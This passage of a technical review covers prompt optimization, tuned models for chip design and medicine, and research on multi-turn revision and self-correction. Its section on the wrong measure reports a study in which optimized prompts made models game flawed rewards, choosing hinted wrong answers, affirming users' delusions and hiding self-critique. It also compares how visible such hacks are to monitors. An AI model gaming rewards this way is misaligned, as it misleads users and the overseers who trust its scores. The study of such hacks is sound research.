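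These results apply as lengths grow without limit, and "sufficiently long" may be longer than anything people use. With B = 5, the formula gives 22,026/n, which is uninformative for texts shorter than about 22,000 tokens.

Yu and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 90 problems from the AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. Adding "Please provide a strict proof step by step" to the prompt did not change how many problems any of the four models solved. Adding a hint condensed from each problem's solution, about a tenth of its length, raised the number solved from 19 to 72 for Qwen-14B and from 59 to 84 for GPT-OSS-120B. When the prompt contained all 90 hints, these two models solved 61 and 77 problems, and sometimes applied a method meant for another problem.

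The paper recommends keeping a prompt's length proportional to the answer's. But the helpful prompts also contained the main idea of the solution, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content. The results better support including relevant information and leaving out the rest. Even the longest prompt worked much better than no prompt, so it evidently didn't obscure the question.

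The last theorem asks whether a prompt that works on the examples will work on new requests. Let T be the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With probability 1 − δ, the success rates on N random examples and on new requests differ, for every prompt of up to L tokens, by at most

(√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N

Keeping the difference within 10 percentage points takes about 1.9 million examples for a 200-token prompt, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 95 percent confidence. The number is large because the guarantee covers every possible prompt of that length. Yu and colleagues also construct a case in which a prompt works on all the examples but fails on almost all other inputs if its length exceeds roughly the number of examples.

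A developer can get a similar guarantee much more easily by setting aside examples that the optimizer never sees. By a standard calculation, about 415 of these examples are enough to compare 100 finished prompts with the same margin and confidence. This protects against prompts that fit the examples by luck, but it doesn't help if the score rewards the wrong behavior.

### Optimizing the wrong measure

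Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without achieving the goal it is meant to track. To study it, Biddulph and Carroll built three environments with a deliberate flaw in the score that GEPA used, which they call the proxy reward. They also calculated a true reward, which reflects what the designers wanted.

- **Hinted questions:** Half the questions in a multiple-choice test came with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a black square beside it. The proxy reward went to the hinted answer when there was one and to the correct answer otherwise.
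- **Trusting users:** Simulated users asked about delusional ideas, for example that a black car was following them everywhere. Summaries of earlier chats showed whether each user trusted AI or was skeptical of it. The model earned reward for agreeing with trusting users and for answering skeptical ones sensibly.
- **Word chains:** The model linked two words through common phrases and then had to list possible flaws in its answer. The judge read this list before scoring the answer, so admitting flaws could lower the score.

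The table shows results for some of the highest-scoring prompts. The hacking rate counts only cases in which the model had an opportunity to hack.

| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions (black square) | 0.89 | 0.39 | 100 |
| Trusting users | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92 |
| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92 |

The prompts described the hacks plainly. In the black-square prompt, the instruction to choose the marked option "overrides all facts, logic, and Question text". The prompt for trusting users sorted people into believers and skeptics and told the model never to debunk a believer's idea. The word-chain prompt told the model to call every link valid and never express doubt about its own answer.

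All three prompts came from runs in which Biddulph and Carroll had told the optimizer model to look for hacks. The last two runs also used sample responses from a model that had already learned the task through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to increase its reward. Without these aids, GEPA still easily found the hacks in the hinted questions, but in each of the other environments only one ordinary run produced a hacking rate above 60 percent. The results are weak evidence of how often GEPA would find a subtle flaw by itself.

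Reinforcement learning was better at raising the proxy reward than prompt optimization, and in two of the three environments no prompt fully matched it. But it needed 20 to 160 times as many runs of the model, and its hacks were harder to detect. Biddulph and Carroll had a model check whether the hack was revealed by the optimized prompts or by the written reasoning of the models trained with reinforcement learning. In the word-chain task, at similar hacking rates, the prompts revealed the hack in 93 percent of hacked responses when GEPA was searching for hacks and 32 percent in the one ordinary run, compared with 1 percent for the trained models' reasoning.

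This advantage may not extend to complicated hacks, because the environments included only hacks that a model can carry out without written reasoning. A model that has to plan a hack step by step may reveal more in its reasoning. A prompt can also encourage a hack indirectly. One prompt included an instruction to use words such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which led the model to support delusions with pseudoscience.

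A developer who spots an instruction in a prompt that encourages reward hacking can delete it, whereas removing a hack from a model's weights is much harder. Biddulph and Carroll had a model do this editing. When the model was given a description of the specific hack, its edits reduced the average hacking rate in the word-chain task from 47 to 25 percent, and the true reward rose. When it was given only a general definition of reward hacking, the rate fell only to 43 percent. The model left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because nobody had told it that the users had asked for a critique.

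## Models tuned for chip design and medicine

Prompt optimizers change the text around a request but not the model. An organization with many documents, or a set of problems with checkable answers, can instead train the model further. Chip design and medicine make a useful comparison because software can simulate a circuit and check it against a correct one, while most medical advice has no equivalent test.

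### What training on a field can supply

Suppose an engineer asks for "an 8-bit counter with a reset" in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The counter adds one on each tick of a clock, and the reset returns it to zero. The request doesn't specify whether the reset acts immediately or waits for the next tick, or whether a 1 or a 0 on the reset wire triggers it. These two choices give four circuits that behave differently.

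Text about chips can teach a model vocabulary and facts, such as what a reset is and how to write one. It can also teach the field's usual defaults. If a company's resets nearly always trigger on 0, a model trained on its designs will tend to write them that way. Training can also give the model feedback on correctness by rewarding only circuits that behave properly in simulation.

The model can't learn from any of this which reset this particular engineer needs, because training ends before the request arrives. The limit on how accurately a model can guess therefore applies to a tuned model too.

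Tuning can still help by narrowing the group of users a model serves. Suppose 60 percent of engineers worldwide want a reset that triggers on 0, but 95 percent at one company want it to trigger on 1. A general model that always picks the more common reading satisfies 5 percent of that company's engineers, and a model tuned on the company's designs could satisfy 95 percent. Stating the convention in one line of the prompt would have the same effect. Tuning makes more sense when there are thousands of such conventions, or when nobody has written them down.

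### ChipNeMo and private knowledge

The chip company NVIDIA tried this on a large scale in 2023. Liu, Ene and colleagues (2023), in *ChipNeMo*, describe how they adapted Meta's general LLaMA2 models to the company's work in four stages:

1. They added about 9,000 tokens for chip terms to the model's vocabulary, which shortened chip texts by 1.6 to 3.3 percent.
2. They continued pretraining on 24 billion tokens, about nine tenths of them from internal design files, documentation, test code and bug reports.
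3. They fine-tuned the model on general conversations and 1,430 examples written by the company's experts.
4. For a chatbot that answered engineers' questions, they added retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt.

For the largest model, the second stage took 20,500 GPU-hours, about 1.2 percent of the GPU-hours used to pretrain LLaMA2 from scratch. The table shows how that stage changed the percentage of correct answers on multiple-choice questions.

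| Topic | LLaMA2-70B | ChipNeMo-70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's own designs | 52.3 | 76.6 | 58.4 |
| Scripts for design tools | 64.9 | 73.9 | 77.4 |
| Bug reports | 56.9 | 65.8 | 63.4 |
| General circuit design | 67.0 | 71.7 | 79.0 |

The gain was 24 points on the company's own designs and less than 5 on general circuits, where GPT-4 was already better. The difference was even clearer when the models wrote scripts for an in-house Python tool. GPT-4 and LLaMA2 almost never produced a working script, even with five attempts at the easier tasks, because they didn't know the tool's commands. GPT-4 did best at summarizing bug reports, which contain most of the information the model needs.

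Putting the right documents in the prompt can replace some of this training. On 88 questions from engineers, human graders scored ChipNeMo 3.31 points above LLaMA2's chat version on a seven-point scale when neither model had retrieval. The gap fell to 1.81 points when both had it.

Continued pretraining could also damage a model's ability to hold a conversation. When Liu and colleagues started with a model that already had this ability, it lost so much of it that they considered the model useless, so they taught the model about chips first and conversation afterward.

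ChipNeMo's scores are now outdated, and any current general model has far more knowledge of circuits than GPT-4 had in 2023. But a general model still lacks the commands for a private tool unless someone supplies them.

### Training on simulation results

ChipNeMo's continued pretraining taught the model to predict chip-design text, whether or not the circuits in it worked. In 2025, several groups added a reward for circuits that pass a simulation. A simulator calculates the value on every wire over time, and a program called a testbench feeds inputs to the simulated circuit and checks the outputs. For the counter, a testbench would trigger the reset, run the clock and compare the count with the expected value at each tick.

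In *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) generate testbenches automatically from a reference circuit. Their software first identifies the reference's inputs, outputs, clock and reset, including the value that triggers the reset. It then feeds the same random inputs to the reference and to the model's circuit. A typical circuit with a clock gets 100 runs of 500 clock cycles with a reset at the start, and another 100 with resets at random times. The software compares the outputs each time the clock changes, for a total of about 200,000 comparisons. The model earns a reward of 1 if every comparison matches and its response has the required format, and 0 otherwise.

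This check is strict, but it misses some errors. When a model inserted subtle errors into correct circuits, the testbenches caught 65 percent of them, compared with 40 percent for testbenches written by the general model DeepSeek-V3. The check can also miss faults that appear only after a long delay. If a timer should raise an alarm after 1,000 cycles, a 500-cycle run that starts from zero ends before the alarm is due, so a circuit with a broken alarm could still earn the full reward.

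A general coding model with 7 billion parameters was first trained to imitate 87,000 solutions by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, whether or not they passed the testbench. Further training on about 3,100 problems with the testbench reward produced CodeV-R1. The table shows the percentage of first attempts that were correct on three tests of Verilog writing.

| Model | RTLLM v1.1 | RTLLM v2 | VerilogEval v2 |
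|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.2 | 36.1 | 31.3 |
| After imitation | 57.4 | 57.2 | 65.2 |
| After testbench reward (CodeV-R1) | 72.9 | 68.0 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o | 41.7 | 56.5 | 64.1 |

Imitation produced most of the improvement, between 21 and 34 points, and the testbench reward added another 4 to 16. The small model overtook its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, on the two RTLLM tests only after this second stage. The second gain came partly from greater consistency. On RTLLM v2, the reward raised success on the first attempt by 10.8 points but pass@10 by only 4.6, so the model could often write a correct circuit before and now needed fewer attempts.

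Training on domain text alone had less predictable effects on Verilog writing. On an earlier VerilogEval test, ChipNeMo's continued pretraining raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 9.0 to 22.4 percent, but the 70-billion-parameter model's score fell from 30.8 to 27.6 percent. The two projects used different models and data, so the comparison is rough. *VeriReason* (2025), which also used testbench feedback, reports up to 2.8 times as many correct first attempts as its baseline models.

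These projects compared their models with general models from early 2025 or earlier. The results show that a checkable reward can make a small model much better, but they are weak evidence that such a model would beat the general models of late 2026.

The training problems also had to be well specified. Zhu and colleagues collected circuits from GitHub and had DeepSeek-V3 describe them in words. They kept a description for the reward stage only if DeepSeek-R1 could write an equivalent circuit from it. This removes a description that omits an unusual reset, because DeepSeek-R1 will probably write the usual one. But if the original reset was the usual one, the description can omit it and still pass. The model being trained therefore learns the usual defaults along with correct code.

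Zhu and colleagues' proof that the filter works assumes that a program and a description match whenever the model always writes that program from that description. Semantic collapse violates this assumption. For example, Claude always returned the largest number for task 294, even though the task's description had a second reading.

### How chip engineers supply context

Engineers who use general models have to provide much of this background themselves. In *Controlling Context*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 hardware and software engineers at a large chip company, all heavy users of its internal AI tools. The tools ran commercial models on secure servers, and some could retrieve company documents.

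None of the engineers considered inaccuracy a reason to avoid the tools, although the researchers had expected accuracy to be the main concern. Chip companies already spend more than half their development effort on verification, and the engineers trusted code review and testing to catch mistakes. They had more trouble getting the tools to account for their situation. Eleven described tools that misread documents, for example by taking a value from a neighboring table cell. Nine received overly generic answers, such as the general steps for solving a problem when they had asked for the solution. Six had trouble with the company's own terminology when using the tools.

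The engineers' most common remedy was to divide the work into small pieces. One got good results with 10 to 20 lines of code, but found that with 100 lines the tool "can start going off the rails a little bit". Engineers also revised their prompts in several rounds, described their job and the role they wanted the tool to play, and pasted in code that showed their team's style.

Retrieval didn't always solve the problem, because teams within a company have different conventions. Moss and colleagues recommend letting each team choose which documents the tool uses. They also want users to see the hidden instructions that developers attach to every prompt. Otherwise, an engineer writing to scientists could struggle for a long time against a hidden instruction to write for schoolchildren.

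The study covers experienced users at one company and didn't test a domain-tuned model. Tuning might have helped with the company's terminology, but the tool would still have lacked information about which team an engineer was on or which version of a programming language the project used.

### Medical models and their base models

Medicine has a huge public literature, so a general model's training data may already include much of what a medical model learns in further training. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the extra training helped. It compared seven medical language models with the general models they were built from, using 13 sets of exam-style questions.

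The researchers optimized the prompt separately for each model, since a format that suits one may not suit another. For each model and question set, they tried 11 formats, each with 10 sets of three worked examples, then used the best of the 110 combinations on new questions. They counted a win only when the difference was statistically significant.

The medical models won 12.1 percent of the comparisons, tied 49.8 percent and lost 38.2 percent. In tests without worked examples, they won 9.4 percent, but this rose to 70.5 percent when the researchers chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and counted any difference as a win. Some of that increase is automatic, because ties almost disappear when any difference counts. Still, a developer who compared models this way would have concluded that medical training usually helps.

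Exam questions also differ from the notes doctors write. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, extended the comparison to ten medical language models and added questions about clinical notes. With three worked examples, the medical models won 26.7 percent of these comparisons and lost 56.7 percent. After the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on examples of the task itself, the medical models did better on medical knowledge questions, but only by 1.6 percent on average, and showed no significant overall advantage on clinical notes.

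Newer medical models have done better against their base models. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and ranked them by average win rate. On the benchmarks with checkable answers, Google's MedGemma 27B scored 0.502, compared with 0.461 for the general Gemma 3 27B. Among the 4-billion-parameter versions, MedGemma scored 0.378 and Gemma 3 scored 0.321. Unlike Jeong and colleagues, Warner and colleagues did not optimize prompts for each model, so prompts may account for some of the difference.

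The strongest general models still led. Baichuan-M3, the best medical model, came eighth on the checkable benchmarks and third on the open-ended ones, where GPT-5.2 came first.

Much of MedGemma's advantage seems to come from better recall. *MedMeta* (2026) tested how well models write the conclusions of meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Model judges rated MedGemma's conclusions above Gemma's when both relied on memory, but the difference was not significant when both received source material.

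*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found that fine-tuning helped more than retrieval. MedGemma 4B, which is tuned for medicine, beat Gemma 3 4B by 6.8 percentage points on 1,273 exam questions, while retrieval helped neither model significantly. But retrieval can replace training only when it finds the right material, and the passages retrieved here were explanations of other exam questions, which may not have contained the facts the models needed.

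Further training in a field doesn't guarantee a better grasp of its vocabulary. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medically tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B did worse than its general counterpart on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about medical terms. The training seems to have put too much weight on parts of the model that respond to jargon, without adding much knowledge.

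Better recall also can't fill in a patient's examination findings or test results, which the vague medical questions in the AGOPS experiments left out.

### Reasons to tune a model anyway

A small tuned model can be a good choice for a narrow task that an organization does in its own way. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with 0.1 billion parameters that sorts patients' online requests into a hospital's categories. After training on the hospital's own data, it outperformed a general model and a medical model, each with billions of parameters. The larger models had no examples to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show that they couldn't do the task. Medical knowledge wasn't enough because the categories followed the hospital's administrative rules, which aren't in medical textbooks.

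Such a model is also cheap to run, and the savings can cover the cost of training if the hospital handles many requests. Larger systems aren't always worth the extra expense. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation in which clinical agents were only modestly more accurate than ordinary models but used more than ten times as many tokens in some settings.

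Another common reason for tuning is privacy, because a hospital or chip company can run a tuned open model on its own machines without sending patient records or designs to an outside provider. But it can also run an untuned open model this way, or arrange for a commercial model to run on secure servers, as the company in the interview study did. Privacy therefore justifies tuning only if the untuned models that meet its privacy needs aren't good enough.

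An organization that runs its own model also decides when to update it. This avoids unannounced changes like the one that made a newer GPT-4o worse at writing skimmable product descriptions. But the model's knowledge gets old. If an internal tool gets a new command, someone can add a page about it to the retrieval system that day, but a tuned model will keep using the old command until the prompt corrects it or the company trains it again.

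### Rubrics and physicians' judgment

Some medical tasks, such as calculating a risk score, have a checkable answer. Warner and colleagues packaged several of these as training environments and ran a short trial of reinforcement learning on them. But most people who ask a medical question want something like "safe and helpful advice", which software can't check against a reference answer.

A rubric makes this aim more specific by dividing it into criteria with points. The best-known example is OpenAI's HealthBench, which *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes as a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The project involved 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries. A model reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. The score is

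score = points for the criteria met / total positive points available

Some criteria carry negative points. Suppose someone writes, "My headache won't go away. What should I take?" A rubric might give 7 points for asking about warning signs such as a fever, 5 for asking about other medicines, and −6 for recommending a dose without knowing what else the person takes. An answer that includes only the question about warning signs but recommends a dose anyway gets 7 − 6 = 1 of the 12 positive points available, a score of about 0.08.

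A rubric can reward a model for identifying missing information, which a test with one correct answer usually doesn't do. In 2025, models still did not reliably seek context on HealthBench, and their worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average.

The physicians who write a rubric still have to decide what belongs in it and how many points each item is worth. Another physician might give the question about other medicines 2 points instead of 5. The grader has to decide whether "Any other symptoms?" counts as asking about warning signs. An answer with harmful advice that nobody anticipated may lose no points.

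Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, avoid rubrics for this reason. They asked 149 US physicians to compare pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. The questions came from doctors who used OpenEvidence, a specialized clinical tool, and each physician judged questions from their own specialty. For each system, the researchers calculated

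win difference = (wins − losses) / number of comparisons

OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percent on accuracy, compared with −1.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 percent for GPT-5.5. It also led on usefulness, source quality, completeness and ease of checking. Its lead in accuracy was smaller on questions from HealthBench, at +14.1 percent.

These results need some caution because OpenEvidence supplied most of the questions and ran the survey, and only 1.2 percent of the physicians it contacted completed it. Feng and colleagues also discuss a study in which general models beat specialized tools, including OpenEvidence. That study used questions from a workplace version of ChatGPT, and 12 physicians from one institution scored the answers with rubrics. The two studies may disagree because each tool suits the questions its own users ask, or because the scoring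 methods favor different answers. Neither study isolates the effect of training on medical text, because a clinical product also includes its own search system and instructions.

Physicians often disagreed with one another as well. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the five qualities and 0.09 on the fifth, which answer was easier to check. Model judges generally picked the same winner as the physicians but ranked the other systems differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers.

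The physicians judged the answers from the written question alone, and half the questions drawn from OpenEvidence contained no information about a patient. An answer could therefore win on all five qualities and still be wrong for the patient the doctor had in mind.

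## Repeated revision without an outside check

Most answers have no test that a computer could run, so a person who dislikes one often tells the model to try again. This is easy but adds almost no information. If advice about a headache is wrong because the model doesn't know what other medicines the person takes, "improve it" doesn't tell the model about them, so its answer is still limited by what it can guess from the prompt. Such revision can help only with mistakes the model could have avoided using the information it already had.

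### Twelve turns of feedback

*Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) tested four models on 50 tasks in each of three areas: scientific ideas, Python code and very hard mathematics. After the first answer, a script prompted the model 11 times to revise its work. Some runs used vague feedback ("improve it", "make it better" or "refine it"). Others asked for a specific improvement, such as a more practical idea, faster code or more detail in each step of a solution.

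Feedback that named a direction usually had the intended effect. When it asked for practical ideas, Claude Sonnet 4's ideas reached nearly perfect feasibility scores by turn 8. But a direction doesn't include a stopping point. In one run on ocean currents, the feedback asked for something more novel and surprising. Claude began with swarms of small sensors that follow the currents, which a judging model rated 6 out of 10 for originality and 5 for feasibility. By turn 3 it was proposing quantum-entangled organisms that form an ocean-sized mind (rated 9 and 1), and by turn 11 its idea involved the universe holding in a sneeze.

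Code was often best on the first turn, before any feedback. In one set of runs, Claude's first programs passed the tests on 90 percent of tasks. The stronger models' pass rates then fell quickly, often to nearly zero by turn 4. Vague feedback also made programs longer, Claude's by a factor of more than 40.

In mathematics, later turns improved accuracy. Claude's rose from 32.4 to 45.2 percent, averaged over the types of feedback. Asking for more detail worked best by far, raising Claude's accuracy to 76 percent. Asking for a different method often left accuracy below 20 percent.

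The design of the experiment explains part of this pattern. After the first turn, the model received only its own last output and the request for a change, not the original task. The original prompt for ideas asked for something feasible in at most 200 words. Later prompts did not repeat these requirements, so an absurd idea was a fair response to "more novel and surprising". A short program rarely describes its task or the names and formats that the tests require, so the decay in code was partly due to the loss of the original instructions. A worked solution tends to restate the problem, which may be one reason the mathematics held up. Code would probably decay less in an ordinary chat, where the first message stays in view.

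The gains in mathematics also look too large. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, went from about 7 percent correct on these olympiad-level problems to 82 percent when asked for more detail. A Gemini model checked whether each answer matched the reference and also scored the reasoning. Llama's reasoning on the last turn averaged only 3.7 out of 10 across all types of feedback, so some of the correct answers probably came without a valid argument.

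Vague feedback can also undo a correct answer. In one problem, the correct answer was a threshold of 14. Told repeatedly to improve its solution, Claude gave wrong answers on the first two turns, found 14 on turn 3 and kept it through turn 6. It then switched to 15 and stayed there until the end. A user who didn't know the answer would have had no reason to stop on turn 6.

### A task revealed in pieces

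Keeping the whole conversation in view doesn't solve the problem. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them one turn at a time. One example in the 2025 version begins, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages explain that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the melting is mentioned will give three hours. The correct answer is five, because 8 of the 20 melt each hour.

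The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries, with ten runs per instruction. A model played the user and chose which piece of the instruction to reveal next. Scores were 39 percent lower on average than when the tested models got the complete instruction at once. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 96.6 to 72.6 on code. When the same pieces arrived together as a bulleted list, models kept 95.1 percent of their original performance, so rewording the instruction into pieces accounts for little of the drop.

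Scoring also favored the conversations. In a conversation, a model could attempt an answer after every message and got credit for its best attempt, while a model given the complete instruction had only one attempt.

To find out whether the models had become less able or less consistent, Laban and colleagues used the spread of scores S across the ten runs:

aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

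Suppose two models both average 60. One scores 60 every time, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The other scores 90 in half its runs and 30 in the rest, so its aptitude is 90 and its unreliability is 60. In the experiment, aptitude fell by 16 percent on average when the instruction arrived in pieces, while unreliability rose by 112 percent. Laban and colleagues conclude that the main change was a loss of reliability.

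This separation between aptitude and unreliability is less clear because four of the six tasks are pass-or-fail. With ten runs, a model that passes eight times and one that passes twice both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, so a large fall in the success rate can leave aptitude unchanged. The result does show that models could often still solve the task in some runs, so starting over is worth trying.

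The drop appeared as soon as the instruction was split into two pieces. In a smaller test with GPT-4o, unreliability rose from 19 points with the complete instruction to 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. Laban and colleagues found that models answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their own wrong answers when new information arrived. Lowering the temperature to zero made single answers much more consistent, but unreliability in conversations stayed around 30 points, because a small difference in an early reply can change all the later ones.

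Repeating the user's information recovered some of the loss. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the model got the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, full list at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

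GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the full list of requirements in a new conversation, but 76.6 when it received the same list at the end of an existing one. The information was complete in both cases, so the earlier exchanges lowered the score. Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to collect all the requirements, then pasting them into a new conversation.

Newer models have the same weakness. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a rerun by Laban's team in which the average drop was 33 percent, though some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. The rerun apparently compares conversations with the single list rather than with the original instruction. The earlier drop would have been about 36 percent by that measure, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The same weakness may explain why the two agents in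 the SWE-Clar tests did worse when they could ask questions throughout the job.

Training can remove much of the gap. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first fine-tuned models on conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for details until it has everything it needs. They then used each model as its own teacher. The original model sees all the pieces in one list and computes token probabilities for an answer. The model in training computes probabilities for the same answer at the end of a conversation, and training moves them toward the teacher's.

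Five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-prompt performance on grade-school mathematics this way. The teacher had no extra information and no greater ability, which suggests that the original drop came mostly from learned behavior rather than a lack of ability. But the models were small, and every conversation eventually supplied all the facts, whereas real users may leave some out.

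### Self-Refine and its critics

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, a method in which a model writes an answer, criticizes it and then rewrites it using the criticism. The method needs no extra training or outside feedback. Javaji and colleagues summarize the reported gains as 5 to 40 percentage points.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), Jie Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not improve on arithmetic and factual questions by reviewing their own answers.

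*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the conflict to how researchers ran the early experiments. Some tests of two other methods, RCI and Reflexion, gave the system access to the correct answers, which a real user wouldn't have. This access can produce large gains even if the system can't find its own mistakes. On a question with four options, for example, a model that picks a new option each time it is told it was wrong will be right by its fourth attempt. RCI's own paper also reported negative results when the method ran without the correct answers.

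Kamoi and colleagues object to Self-Refine for a different reason. They classify it as a method that doesn't use correct answers but has weak first prompts. If the first prompt leaves out a requirement that the request for criticism mentions, the second answer will be better because the instructions are better. Putting the requirement in the first prompt might have worked just as well. Kamoi and colleagues therefore argue that a fair test has to start from the best answer the model can give with the same information.

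A review of papers up to May 2024 found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks. Prompting alone could work when an answer splits into parts that are easy to check separately, such as a list of names. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback, or after large-scale training in correction.

### Repairs and breaks

Revision changes wrong answers into right ones, but it also does the reverse. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) expresses the balance as a formula. Let a be the share of answers that are right before a round of revision, r the share of wrong answers that the round repairs, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. The share that is right afterward is

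a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)r

Accuracy therefore rises only if

(1 − a)r > ab

The left side counts the wrong answers that revision repairs, and the right side counts the right answers that it breaks. A model that is usually right has few answers to repair and many to break, so revision can lower its accuracy even when r is larger than b.

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), eight models checked their own work. Their revisions corrected 10.8 percent of the wrong answers and made 3.9 percent of the right ones wrong. The table applies these rates to 1,000 answers from three hypothetical models.

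| Right before revision | Repaired | Broken | Right afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 65 | 16 | 449 |
| 700 | 32 | 27 | 705 |
| 900 | 11 | 35 | 876 |

Revision breaks even when accuracy is r / (r + b), or about 73 percent, where r is the share of wrong answers it repairs and b is the share of right answers it breaks. A real model that is right 90 percent of the time would have its own rates and might break far fewer answers, but its r would have to be at least nine times its b to keep its accuracy from falling.

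If the rates stay the same from round to round, repeated revision moves accuracy toward the break-even point, whether it starts above or below it. The hypothetical model that started at 90 percent would fall to about 77 percent after ten rounds. The 2025 paper found nearly constant rates over several rounds for Llama 3 8B, though the rates vary with the model, the task and the prompt.

The formula also shows why access to the correct answers makes revision look good. A system that revises only wrong answers has b = 0, so its accuracy can't fall. An exact checker has the same effect if the system stops once an answer passes.

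### Finding the mistake

Samanta and colleagues tried to raise the repair rate by having models look for their own errors. The model writes its reasoning one step at a time. If a check rejects the final answer, the model looks for the first faulty step, the software deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there.

When the researchers told the models which answers were wrong, this method improved results by 15 to 31 percent. Models were 2.7 times as likely to reach a correct answer when the remaining steps contained no error as when they still had one. Writing in separate steps made errors easier to find. Depending on the model, 36 to 90 percent of searches left only sound steps, compared with 17 to 67 percent when the reasoning was continuous text. These figures depend on three Claude models' judgments of where the first error was.

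The models did worse when they had to decide which answers needed work. They flagged about three quarters of the wrong answers, but also a quarter of the right ones. As the rounds went on, they recognized a smaller share of the right answers still under review. This may be partly because the easy ones to recognize had already left the loop. Even so, a version that passed the model's notes on each error to the next attempt matched or beat Self-Refine on every model with at least 14 billion parameters.

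*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports that a more accurate model may be worse at repairing its mistakes. Three models attempted 500 grade-school math problems and then reviewed the ones they got wrong.

| Model | Problems solved (%) | Wrong answers | Repaired (%) | Repaired after guessing the faulty step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0 | 30 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4 | 168 | 26.8 | 15.5 |
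| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4 | 148 | 29.1 | 12.8 |

Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. A model can easily catch an arithmetic slip on a second reading, but if it misinterpreted the problem, it may do so again. In Li's data, calculation slips made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors and 22 percent of DeepSeek's.

The evidence for the paradox is thin. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and repaired five, so the 95 percent confidence interval for its repair rate runs from 6 to 35 percent and overlaps the other models' intervals. The models also classified their own errors. All three are well behind current models.

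A strong model has little to gain from revision even if the paradox is false. With DeepSeek's accuracy and repair rate, revision would lower the score if it changed more than about 1.1 percent of the right answers to wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the threshold is 13.6 percent. If DeepSeek repaired errors as often as GPT-3.5, its threshold would still be only 1.7 percent. Li had the models review only wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show how many right answers they would have made wrong.

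In the last column, pointing to a faulty step made two of the models worse, which seems to conflict with Samanta and colleagues' results. (Li's abstract reports harm to all three, but DeepSeek repaired eight errors instead of five.) The models had guessed the location themselves, and a wrong guess leads a model to revise a sound step and leave the real error in place. Samanta and colleagues saw a similar effect when their models kept an early error and continued from it.

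### Checking by another model

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts, and it is a particular problem when a model checks itself. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared self-checking with checking by other models, using 37 models and nine sets of questions, from Sudoku to graduate-level science.

In their setup, one model keeps producing answers until the checker accepts one. With enough attempts, the share of final answers that are right approaches the share of accepted answers that are right. The benefit of the checker is therefore

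gain = P(right | accepted) − P(right)

Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time, and a checker accepts 90 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 82 percent of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 80 percent of the wrong ones, the gain is only 3 points. When Lu and colleagues ran the procedure with up to ten attempts per question, the formula predicted well which pairs of models would gain most.

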